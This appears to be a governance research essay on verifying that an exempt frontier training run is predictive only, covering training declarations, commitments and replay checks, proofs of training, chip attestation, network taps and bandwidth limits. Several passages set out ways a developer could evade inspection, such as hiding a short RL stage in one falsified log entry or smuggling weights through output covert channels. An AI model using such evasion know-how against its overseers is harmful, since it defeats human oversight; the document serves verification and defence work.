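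In a pure next-token run, the developer starts from random weights, trains on 42 trillion tokens and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. This meets the first three conditions. Condition 4 takes more work because a recent web crawl will contain some transcripts that agents produced. If these made up a thousandth of the data, they would total 42 billion tokens. The developer has to run the approved screening and record what the screening removed. An ordinary pretrained language model can therefore qualify, and lawmakers who share LawZero's worries about human imitation would have to add a condition on the format of the data.

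If the developer trains on agents' transcripts as ordinary text, the run fails condition 4, and it also fails condition 3 if anyone kept only the successful attempts. The rule doesn't exclude all transcripts, because a predictor meant to check agents' actions should know something about what agents do. Instead, it allows transcripts as context. The training software can show the model an agent's action, leave those tokens out of the loss, and train the model to predict what happened next in the environment. An inspector can check this in the code. The model would still learn about agents, but training would not directly reward it for reproducing their choices.

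Suppose the developer of a predictor adds a small RL stage to teach it the answer format. The model generates 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each and is rewarded whenever it gives a probability in the required form. This takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, less than two millionths of the declared run. The whole cluster could do it in 20 seconds, or in a little over three minutes at a tenth of the efficiency. The stage is probably harmless, but it fails condition 3. The developer loses little by leaving it out, because it can instead train on examples that a simple program wrote, or have the output software accept only correctly formatted answers.

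Scientist AI would need an exception for its Explainer, which would probably be trained by a method resembling RL. A schedule to the law could grant one for a component that has separate weights and a reward based on fixed data, but the component would remain subject to the general ceiling on RL. If the Predictor were then trained on statements selected by the Explainer, the schedule would also have to permit that flow of data.

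### Zero or a small amount of RL

The formatting stage looks like a good argument for a small RL allowance, but an allowance would be harder for an inspector to apply than a total ban. Under a ban, a reward function in the training code or a folder of scored rollouts is enough to open a case, and proof that the developer used either on the exempt model is enough to decide it. With an allowance, the developer could legitimately have both, so the inspector would have to establish how much RL took place, over how many months and on which copies of the weights.

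They would also have to agree on what to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's compute thresholds, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute for training a reward model, or the parent model in distillation, doesn't count. The guidelines allow providers' estimates to be off by 30%. For the declared run, that margin is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, enough for 1,500 post-training runs of the largest size MIRI's draft would allow.

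Even an accurate count of the RL used in training would do little to show whether a model is agentic, because the same amount can teach a model to format its answers or to pursue tasks. The inspectorate would have to examine every permitted reward as well as the amount of RL.

A total ban makes the evidence that inspectors find much easier to interpret, which seems worth the loss of some useful training methods, including the RL on existing text that Dong and colleagues tested. It doesn't make concealed RL easier to find, because a short, undeclared stage leaves the same faint trace in the compute records whether the limit is zero or 10^21 FLOP. The ban is also less clear-cut for data than for code, since condition 4 has to allow for transcripts that screening misses.

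### The declaration

The developer should file the code, objective and data sources before the run starts, and add the other entries as they become available. A fingerprint in the table below is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes.

| Field | What the developer declares | Example for the 145-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fingerprints of all programs that prepare data, train the model or choose checkpoints, plus any changes approved in advance | Training code, with restarts after hardware faults approved |
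| Objective | Loss formula, weights on examples, rule for choosing the final checkpoint | Next-token loss, equal weights, lowest loss on held-out text |
| Data sources and generators | Origin and collection date of each source, who or what produced it, every filter | 42 trillion tokens from books, instruments and a screened web crawl |
| Chips | Type, number and location, total compute and method of estimating it | 100,000 H100-class chips at one site, 5.0×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
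| Dates | Start, end and every interruption | 145 days of training, with a log of pauses |
| Checkpoints | Schedule, fingerprints and storage location | One every six hours, about 580 in all |
| Later training | Every later change to the weights, its code, data and compute | None |

Several of these entries have precedents. The European Commission expects providers of the largest models to report estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it. In the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It site, the agency approves a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance and can request checkpoints, including the final model.

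The entry for generators should distinguish people, instruments, ordinary programs, AI models and agents. It should also allow "unknown", because nobody can identify the author of every web page, and people filling in the form would otherwise record guesses as facts. The inspectorate could then limit the amount of unknown material or require stricter screening of it.

The later-training entry has to stay open for as long as anyone holds the weights. The European Commission similarly interprets a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run and including all later development by the same provider.

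### Who has to prove what

The developer should have to show that its system is non-agentic, because it has the records and wants the exemption. Similarly, EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and a provider who disagrees has to supply the evidence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider's obligations stay in force while the Commission considers the argument, and safeguards are not accepted as a reason to drop the classification. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be misleading.

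A predictor exemption could adopt all of this. The law would presume that any run above the ceiling is forbidden until the developer shows otherwise, and a run that broke the training rule would stay forbidden even if the developer promised to install a guardrail. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had powers that could support such a presumption. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

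A treaty body would have less power over a state that refused to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that it could presume a violation from the refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site, by contrast, treats an ordinary run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency extends the period. An exempt run should require explicit approval, because otherwise an understaffed inspectorate could approve a 5×10^26 FLOP run by failing to respond in time.

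A developer can account for the chips it has declared, but it can't prove that it has no others or that no one has stolen a copy of the weights. The inspectorate has to search for hidden chips itself, using chip registries and other evidence from outside the company.

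## Checking a declared run from its records and by re-running parts of it

The surest way to check the declared run would be to repeat all of it, by loading the developer's code and data onto another 100,000 chips, training for 145 days and seeing whether the same weights come out. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to re-run only small parts. These work only if the developer can't predict which parts the inspectorate will pick, and can't alter the records after finding out.

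### Committing to the records

By publishing the hashes in its declaration, the developer fixes its records without showing them to anyone. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

A Merkle tree lets the developer show that a batch belongs to the committed dataset without supplying all 42 trillion tokens, which checking a single hash of the whole dataset would require. Suppose the run has a million steps, each of which trains on a batch of 42 million tokens and takes 12.5 seconds. The developer hashes every batch, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a batch belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies the batch and 20 other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root.

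The check then goes as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the starting weights, and the dataset in the order in which training will use it.
2. During training, it commits to the weights after every step.
3. Once those commitments are in, the inspectorate draws steps at random and names them.
4. For each one, the developer loads the code, the batch and the weights from before the step onto a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides have secured. The cluster checks them against the commitments.
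5. The cluster re-runs the step and compares the result with the weights the developer committed to.

Inspectors need to see only the hashes and the outcome. But the cluster briefly holds the developer's most valuable secrets, and a rival state has to believe that the cluster neither leaks them nor fakes results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such infrastructure "a tall order".

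A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run one training step in about 21 minutes. But the declaration in the running example has the developer save a checkpoint only every six hours, and re-running the six hours of training between checkpoints would take the same cluster 25 days. Saving the weights at every step would require 4 terabytes of storage per step, or 4 million terabytes in all. A re-run also needs the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, and saving those would require more storage still.

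Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, suggest keeping a rolling window of recent weights. For this run, a window of 100 steps would take 400 terabytes and cover the last 21 minutes, so the inspectorate would have to choose which steps to check during the run. Choi and colleagues instead suggest that the developer re-run a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, and let the inspectorate pick among those checkpoints. Each re-run would occupy all 100,000 chips for six hours.

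### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The idea of re-running parts of a log comes from a scheme for showing who had trained a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had the trainer record intermediate weights, the data it used between them, signatures of those data, and settings such as the model's architecture. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the test for a valid log compactly:

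$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\; g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every entry } i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights at entry $i$, $x_i$ for the data that came next, $g$ for the training procedure and $d$ for a distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small differences between machines.

The scheme was meant to ensure that producing a false log took at least as much computation as honest training. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), undermined this, and *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the method to scientific research, accepts that an adversary can build a passing log with less computation. The scheme was vulnerable because it let the trainer choose convenient starting weights and data, and because it tolerated large enough discrepancies between the log and the re-run for a false log to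 pass.

Jia and colleagues only had to stop someone who would spend less than the original run cost, but a regulator faces a developer seeking an exemption, who has already paid for a real run and might pay more to disguise it.

Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data for that opponent. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints, and has to derive its random seed from the data:

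$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins strings together, and $r$ is a short number that the developer picks, which allows it to run more than one experiment. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one comma in one document changes both unpredictably, so the developer can't work backwards from finished weights to starting weights and a data order that would produce them. For an exempt run, the seed also confirms that training began from random weights.

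Choi and colleagues list as a limitation that their protocol doesn't apply to RL, where nobody knows the data in advance, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats the point. For a predictor exemption, this limitation is closer to an advantage, because a developer who commits to the entire dataset before the first step can't include rollouts from the model being trained. Inspectors therefore don't have to recognise on-policy data. The dataset could still contain rollouts from earlier models. Choi and colleagues also describe a variant in which the developer commits to a series of datasets, each before its use. The developer of an exempt run should avoid this variant or justify every later dataset, since the second could contain outputs from the model trained on the first.

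They also found a test that needs no re-training. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than comparable text it hasn't seen, and the effect then fades. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens. For each segment of data, this advantage was on average largest at the next checkpoint. The pattern was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data it was supposedly just trained on, the developer probably invented the checkpoint.

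Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as training. For the declared run, that is still 4.5 million chip-hours, or half a year on a 1,000-chip trusted cluster. The memorisation test also can't detect undeclared additions, because the inspectorate doesn't know which text to try.

### Differences between chips

Two honest runs of the same code can give different weights, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. Different types of chip split large sums differently, and the discrepancies grow over many steps. Even with identical chips, a trusted cluster has this problem if it splits a batch among 1,000 chips when the developer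 split it among 100,000.

The simplest response is to accept differences within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure how far the re-run weights are from the declared ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for paid training services, a committee replays random intervals and checks the results against a boundary set by experiment. But any change smaller than the tolerance passes. Choi and colleagues say their protocol can't detect small modifications to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor.

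*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the tolerance. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which erases most discrepancies. A few values fall so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another down, so the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor copies this where needed. On three types of Nvidia chip, the method produced identical weights for an image network of 23 million weights, trained in full, and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights as proof-of-learning does.

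If re-running the training reproduces the weights exactly, comparing two hashes is enough to check a segment. If the hashes differ after a re-run of a six-hour segment, the two sides can compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where the first difference arose, and so on. They can find the first disputed step among the segment's 1,728 in eleven comparisons. This matters in a treaty because the inspectorate can then show a third party one small computation that the developer got wrong.

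Srivastava and colleagues left training spread over many chips to future work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose making all the chips add in a fixed order, and report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% for a model of 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Fixing the order is much harder with one common way of splitting a layer across chips, and the existing settings for doing so reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89%. An inspectorate could make a fixed order a condition of approval, but developers of the largest models would need new software first.

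### How many steps to re-run

If a fraction $f$ of the recorded steps is false, $k$ independent random checks catch at least one with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a false step if 1% of the steps are false, and about 3,000 checks do if 0.1% are false. In the declared run, 3,000 checks amount to one every 70 minutes and would keep the 1,000-chip cluster busy for 43 days. That is 0.3% of the run's compute, which seems a reasonable amount to require for an exemption.

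Unfortunately, $f$ depends on how many log entries are false, not on how much hidden training each one conceals. A developer who mixed undeclared data into the whole run would have falsified many steps, but one who paused the run for a short undeclared RL stage and then resumed it would have falsified only one, since everything before and after it replays correctly. Checking $k$ of the $N$ steps catches a single false step with probability $k/N$, which is 0.3% for 3,000 checks out of a million. To reach 95%, the inspectorate would have to re-run 95% of the training.

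Verifiers therefore need to check suspicious segments as well as random ones. The most useful clue is how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. When Choi and colleagues joined two separate training runs into one transcript, the weights jumped abruptly at the join. They also added undeclared data to single segments of 1,000 steps, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. Both additions produced a visible spike in weight movement, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. They concede that a modest addition confined to a few segments would escape detection.

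An RL stage of 10^23 FLOP is probably near that limit. That is as much compute as 200 steps of the declared run, or 12% of a six-hour segment, and much of it would go into generating rollouts, which doesn't change the weights. The stage would also take the cluster at least 42 minutes, a gap that chip-hour accounting might reveal.

A finer log makes such a stage harder to hide. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact sketch of the weights at every update, by projecting each weight matrix onto a few fixed directions, and replay a random 1% of updates. On language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, this lengthened training by at most 19% in their sharded tests. It almost always caught additions, removals and substitutions of data that were large enough to poison a model. But those changes were spread evenly over the run, and a 1% replay rate still catches a single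 false update only about 1% of the time. With a sketch of every update, the inspectorate can compare how far the weights move at each step. Two hundred steps' worth of training packed into one step should stand out more than the same amount spread over six hours.

Their prototype relies on an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machines, which they assume the trainer can't forge. That assumption is reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but not for a treaty, where the inspectorate would want hardware it trusts to sign the records.

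### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted cluster. The developer would compute a proof that a committed program, applied to committed data and weights, gives the committed result. Anyone could check the proof in seconds without seeing the program's secret inputs, and a proof of a false claim would have a negligible chance of passing.

Producing the proof takes the most computation, because the developer's software has to restate the original computation as equations between whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. In the November 2026 review by Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the largest model with a proved training step has 13 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as the model in the running example. That step also used a light form of fine-tuning, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on.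 Proofs for models of 3 to 13 billion weights took two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cuts the proving time to 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the proofs into one certificate, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model it used.

Proofs of full training, in which every weight changes, exist only for networks with up to tens of millions of weights. The Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million weights. Even if proving a step were only a thousand times slower than running it, as in the fine-tuning proofs, proving 3,000 steps of the declared run would take three times as much compute as the whole run.

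Some researchers reduce the computation by proving less. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on it. They estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens would take 131 seconds, however long the training took. This could confirm that a checkpoint predicts text as well as the developer says. It doesn't show how the weights were produced, and a model trained with RL may also predict text well.

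Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove randomly chosen operations from a full-scale run, using the chips' actual arithmetic and an independent record of the traffic between them. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the developer's training costs, excluding the proofs, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. Their design doesn't yet cover RL, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and are common among the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers, describes real-time proofs of inference as increasingly plausible and lists assurance of training as a direction for future research. For now, an inspectorate would have to rely on re-running parts of the training.

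### What a perfect replay leaves open

If every re-run matches exactly, the inspectorate has established, within the limits of sampling, only that the declared code and data produced these weights. A developer who trained on a strong agent's successful transcripts and recorded them as web text would still pass, so someone also has to read the code and examine the data.

The code is the easier of the two to check. Liang and colleagues use the same next-token loss for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, multiplying each token's term by a mask. The mask is 1 for tokens the model should learn to predict and 0 for tokens that only serve as context. Pretraining sets it to 1 nearly everywhere, while instruction tuning sets it to 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response. Preference training uses a different loss formula but doesn't change the model's own code. A permitted run and a forbidden one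 can therefore differ by only a few lines of code.

An inspector should start from those lines and work outwards. For agent transcripts that the rule admits as context, the mask has to be 0 on the agent's actions and 1 on what the environment did next. If the two values are swapped, the same code and files train the model to act. The inspector should then check any numbers that multiply the loss and where they come from, and count duplicates, since a document that appears five times has roughly the effect of one with five times the weight. Code that samples text from the model during training needs an explanation, as does code that loads another model's weights or reads files written after the run began. The rule for choosing the checkpoint must depend on prediction loss and not on a test of skill.

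The trusted cluster should build its program from the source code that the inspectors read, so that the results won't match if the developer ran something else. This doesn't guarantee that the inspectors understood the code. Baker and colleagues say that research is still needed on how to test for code and data designed to evade partial re-running.

The dataset is too large to read in full, so inspectors have to sample again. If agent transcripts make up 0.1% of it, 3,000 random passages will include at least one with 95% probability. A set of 1.25 million rollouts of 500 tokens each, enough for the 10^22 FLOP stage described earlier, would be 0.0015% of the data, and finding one with the same probability would take about 200,000 passages. An AI model inside the trusted cluster could check that many and output only totals, provided both sides trusted the model. A single transcript would be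 weak evidence of a violation, because the rule allows traces that survive screening, but thousands from one source would be hard to explain as such traces.

Selection is easier to see in a group of attempts than in a single one, because an unfiltered group contains failures. Suppose the developer declares that a model wrote the solutions to some programming problems and that nobody filtered them. The inspectorate runs that model on the same problems, and it succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that 20 unfiltered attempts would all succeed is about one in 100 trillion, so if all 20 sampled solutions pass their tests, someone selected them. This test requires the developer to keep the weights and prompts of every model that generated data. The developer can't keep the weights of a model it rented from another company, which is a good reason to refuse data from rented models or tightly cap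 the amount.

Much of this checking fails on synthetic data of unknown origin. If another model has paraphrased a transcript, the format that would have identified it is gone, but a model trained on the paraphrase may still learn some of the transcript's lessons about getting things done. A ban on machine-written text would solve this problem but would probably also exclude Scientist AI, since its ingest stage rewrites all the raw sources as statements.

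For such a run, the inspectorate could have the developer commit to the raw sources, the rewriting program and its output. The trusted cluster would then repeat the rewriting for a random sample. Inspectors would still need to examine the raw sources, and the best evidence about those comes from outside the company. A web page that an independent archive stored in 2019 can't contain the work of a 2026 agent. Inspectors can measure what share of the sources has no such archived copy, and the law can limit that share, but for those sources they have to take the developer's word for where the text came from.

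## Attesting the run with chips and network devices

Re-running random steps rarely catches a short forbidden stage. If the chips kept a signed record of everything they ran, inspectors would have a better chance of finding one, because they could examine every entry instead of a sample. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and data it ran.

### From a key to a certificate

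An attested training run would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in a protected part of each chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, but nobody should be able to read it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.
2. When the chip starts up, it hashes each layer of system software before running it. With secure boot, it also refuses any software that an approved party, normally the manufacturer, hasn't signed.
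3. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number that the inspectorate has just sent, which stops the developer from reusing an old statement. The inspectorate compares the hashes with those of software it has already examined.
4. That software then records whatever the developer loads. In a design by the company EQTY, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes, keys in the CPU and GPU sign the record of the software loaded first, and a temporary session key signs the training code and data loaded later.
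5. At the end, the session key signs a workload certificate, which links the final weights to the code and data that produced them.

The exempt run's certificate would contain hashes of the training program and the final weights, the root of the Merkle tree over the 42 trillion tokens, and the random seed. An outsider could check the signature on a laptop and compare the entries with the developer's declaration without seeing any code or data.

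A developer could still hide a certificate that showed a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as numbering the certificates with a counter in the chip that can only go up. A developer that hands over certificates 1 to 40 and 42 to 60 then has to explain what happened to number 41. Chips could also slow down unless they regularly received confirmation that the inspectorate had their certificates. The chips in a cluster would also have to check each other's software, because otherwise a chip that keeps no log could take part in the run.

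### What current chips can sign

Much of this hardware is already on sale. Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. This technology protects code and data from the machine's owner while they are in use, and it can sign a record of the program that ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

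Many rented chips give the customer no way to obtain the manufacturer's attestation, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that most protected environments now available are on CPUs, which are often too slow to train a large model. Its workaround keeps the weights and the update rule on the protected CPU, sends the heavy arithmetic to ordinary GPUs, and recomputes a random sample of their results.

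Even a perfect signature wouldn't show that a run had a predictive objective, because a hash identifies a file without describing its contents. If a developer stores the loss mask in the data files, one run could mask out an agent's actions, as the rule requires, while another trains on them. The two certificates would show the same code and differ only in the hash of the data, which looks like a random string either way. Likewise, a certificate for training on filtered successes looks just like one for training on web text. Inspectors still have to read the code and sample the data, but they can use the certificate to confirm that the files they examined are the ones the chips used.

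Researchers are trying to make certificates more informative. *PAL*M* (2026) attests to properties of datasets and training across CPUs and GPUs, using hashes that don't depend on the order of the items. An inspector could use such a hash to confirm that the model was trained on exactly the documents that came out of an approved screening program, even if the software shuffled them in between. EVOLVE, the system in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), aims to prove which operations ran inside a protected virtual machine, not just which program was loaded.

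Security is a bigger worry. Baker and colleagues expect that current chips can be hacked, and past attacks support this. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component with a high security certification. Intel reports that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. *PAL*M* cites a newer attack, TEE.fail, which intercepts traffic between a processor and its memory. Such an attack is a serious problem here because the developer under inspection has physical possession of the machines. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware that has already shipped, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

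### Devices outside the chip

Another approach is to monitor traffic on the cables between AI chips, without changing the chips themselves. A network tap copies some of the traffic so that a trusted cluster can compare it with the declared workload. Inspectors could add taps to an existing data centre, and taps are easier to secure than AI chips because they do only one job, while the chips are designed for speed.

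Taps would be easier to add between servers than within them. Chips within a server exchange terabytes per second over proprietary connections, so tapping those would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building. Between servers, the rate is closer to 100 gigabytes per second. Even at that rate, a tap would fill a terabyte drive every 10 seconds, or 1.25 million drives during the 145-day run, so it could keep only a random sample.

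A sample of traffic should still catch more than a sample of training steps. An RL stage of 10^23 FLOP hidden in one false log entry would occupy the whole cluster for at least 42 minutes. If a tap on each of 12,500 servers kept a random 0.1% of its traffic, each tap would record about 2.5 seconds of that stage. The inspectorate would almost certainly have the evidence but might not recognise it. Baker and colleagues propose using the taps to also capture the small programs sent to the chips, then re-running some of them and checking that together they amount to the declared code and nothing else. They describe this last check as an unsolved problem.

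Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because they can't read traffic that the chips have encrypted. The developer would have to share its keys with the trusted cluster or switch the encryption off during normal operation.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping only the links between the data centre and the outside world. Their gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the developer keeps the originals in case the inspectorate asks for them. Spare fields in packet headers and the timing of packets could both carry hidden messages, so the gateway overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The developer and the inspectorate both contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so the developer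 can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectorate, and neither side has to trust the other's processor.

In a data centre that serves customers, the largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Re-running a model doesn't always give exactly the same text, and a developer could hide about 0.1 bits per token in the permitted variation. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

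The exempt cluster should be easier to monitor at its boundary because it has no customers during training. The data can go in before training starts, and little besides checkpoints has to come out. But a gateway at the boundary is better at detecting stolen results than forbidden work inside the cluster. If the developer ran a short RL stage there, the resulting model would leave as the declared checkpoint, with a correct hash.

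The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and Cankaya and colleagues still list such devices among proposed solutions. Limited funding may be part of the reason, as Baker and colleagues mention only $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024.

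### What exists and what is missing

The assessment by Baker and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in 2025, is still a fair guide to what an inspectorate could use:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and confidential computing | Commercial versions, probably hackable | Dedicated security hardware with open, heavily tested designs |
| Workload certificates | A limited open-source version | A way to identify code, weights and data that a developer has disguised |
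| Taps between servers | Possibly suitable commercial devices | Versions that both sides have vetted |
| Taps between chips | None | A redesign of the connections |
| Analysis of tapped traffic | Outline protocols | A method that shows only the declared code ran |

They conclude that developers will probably be able to get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress on these problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar judgement from a framework for auditing AI companies. The framework has four levels, and hardware attestation belongs to the highest, which is described as not yet feasible.

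Research advanced in 2026 with EVOLVE, *PAL*M* and the gateway design, but nobody has yet reported building the gateway. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second.

The new commercial products have a different purpose. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes a tool that lists the AI models and software running on a cluster, partly because two machines can run different code under the same label. The tool would help an honest operator keep records, but it covers only recognised kinds of workload, and signing the deployment files is optional. The two standard configurations that include the tool are for running models, not training them.

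Politicians have focused more on where chips are than on what they do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use a tool that proves each chip's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. In Congress, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's defence bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Neither measure requires chips to report anything about training, but a chip that can prove its location already has a protected key and a way to report, which workload certificates also need.

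### Bandwidth limits and RL

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows inspectors to limit the bandwidth between chips in order to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors could set this up with only minor changes to existing technology and wouldn't need to see code.

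For a predictor exemption, a bandwidth limit tends to restrict the predictive training that the exemption allows more than the RL it is meant to exclude. Ordinary predictive training needs the most bandwidth. RL spends much of its computation on inference to generate rollouts, which are short pieces of text and take little bandwidth to send.

Suppose inspectors limited each rack of 100 chips to 100 kilobytes per second. The running example's 2 trillion weights take up 4 terabytes and would take 15 months to enter a rack. An RL stage of 10^22 FLOP produces 1.25 million rollouts, or about 2.5 gigabytes of text, which a thousand racks could send out in 25 seconds. The racks would still need updated weights from time to time, but racks serving the exempt model would already hold the original weights, so only the changes would have to be sent in.

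In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer considers a developer who has about 5% of its chips in undeclared data centres and uses the rest, under inspection, for inference. Clymer thinks this developer could probably continue RL at close to its normal efficiency under the inspection methods that existed as prototypes. Most rollouts teach the model little, so only a small share have to leave the inspected servers. The updates can also be hours old without doing much harm, and at 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte part of a model would arrive in about eight hours.

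Clymer thinks meeting any one of three thresholds would probably stop this. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the computation or memory on the declared servers, wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic for hidden data. The prototypes Clymer looked at left about 1%. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of 0.1 bits per token is a little over 0.5% of what a token could carry, which is more than 50 times Clymer's limit. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's outputs exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, so this figure could fall a lot.

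In a later edit, Clymer was more hopeful, expecting prototypes of some of these measures within a few months. One reader objected that recomputing outputs means giving the weights to an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside, but pointed to research on splitting a model into a small secret part and a large part that is useless without it. Another reader proposed checking that the registered weights fill so much of each chip's memory that no room is left for training, and noted that this requires the inspectors' code to run on the developer's machines. Clymer called the measure valid but had focused on methods that don't require trust in existing hardware. An exemption could make running the inspectorate's code a condition of approval, though the inspectorate would still have to trust the chips it ran on.

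A bandwidth limit could therefore be useful on the chips that serve the exempt model, as long as the inspectorate also accounts for nearly all of the work those chips do. The inspectorate can't impose such a limit during the exempt run.

### A log that could support "predictive only"

The log for the exempt run would need to contain:

- the identity and start-up hashes of every chip in the cluster, including after each restart;
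- the hash of the training program that inspectors have read, the random seed and the starting weights;
- for every update, fingerprints of the weights and running averages before and after it, the batch, the mask and any weights on individual examples;
- every other program that ran on the chips between the first update and the last, with the chip-hours it used;
- the prediction losses that decided which checkpoint the developer kept.

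Liu and Sharma's log already provides much of the third item. Each entry ties the state before an update to the batch and the state after it, and a signature links the entry to the previous one, so nobody can insert or remove an update without detection. The log also lets someone who has the final model, but not the dataset, check whether a particular passage was used in training. An inspector with a collection of known agent transcripts could look them up one by one. This wouldn't find paraphrases, because a changed passage has a different hash.

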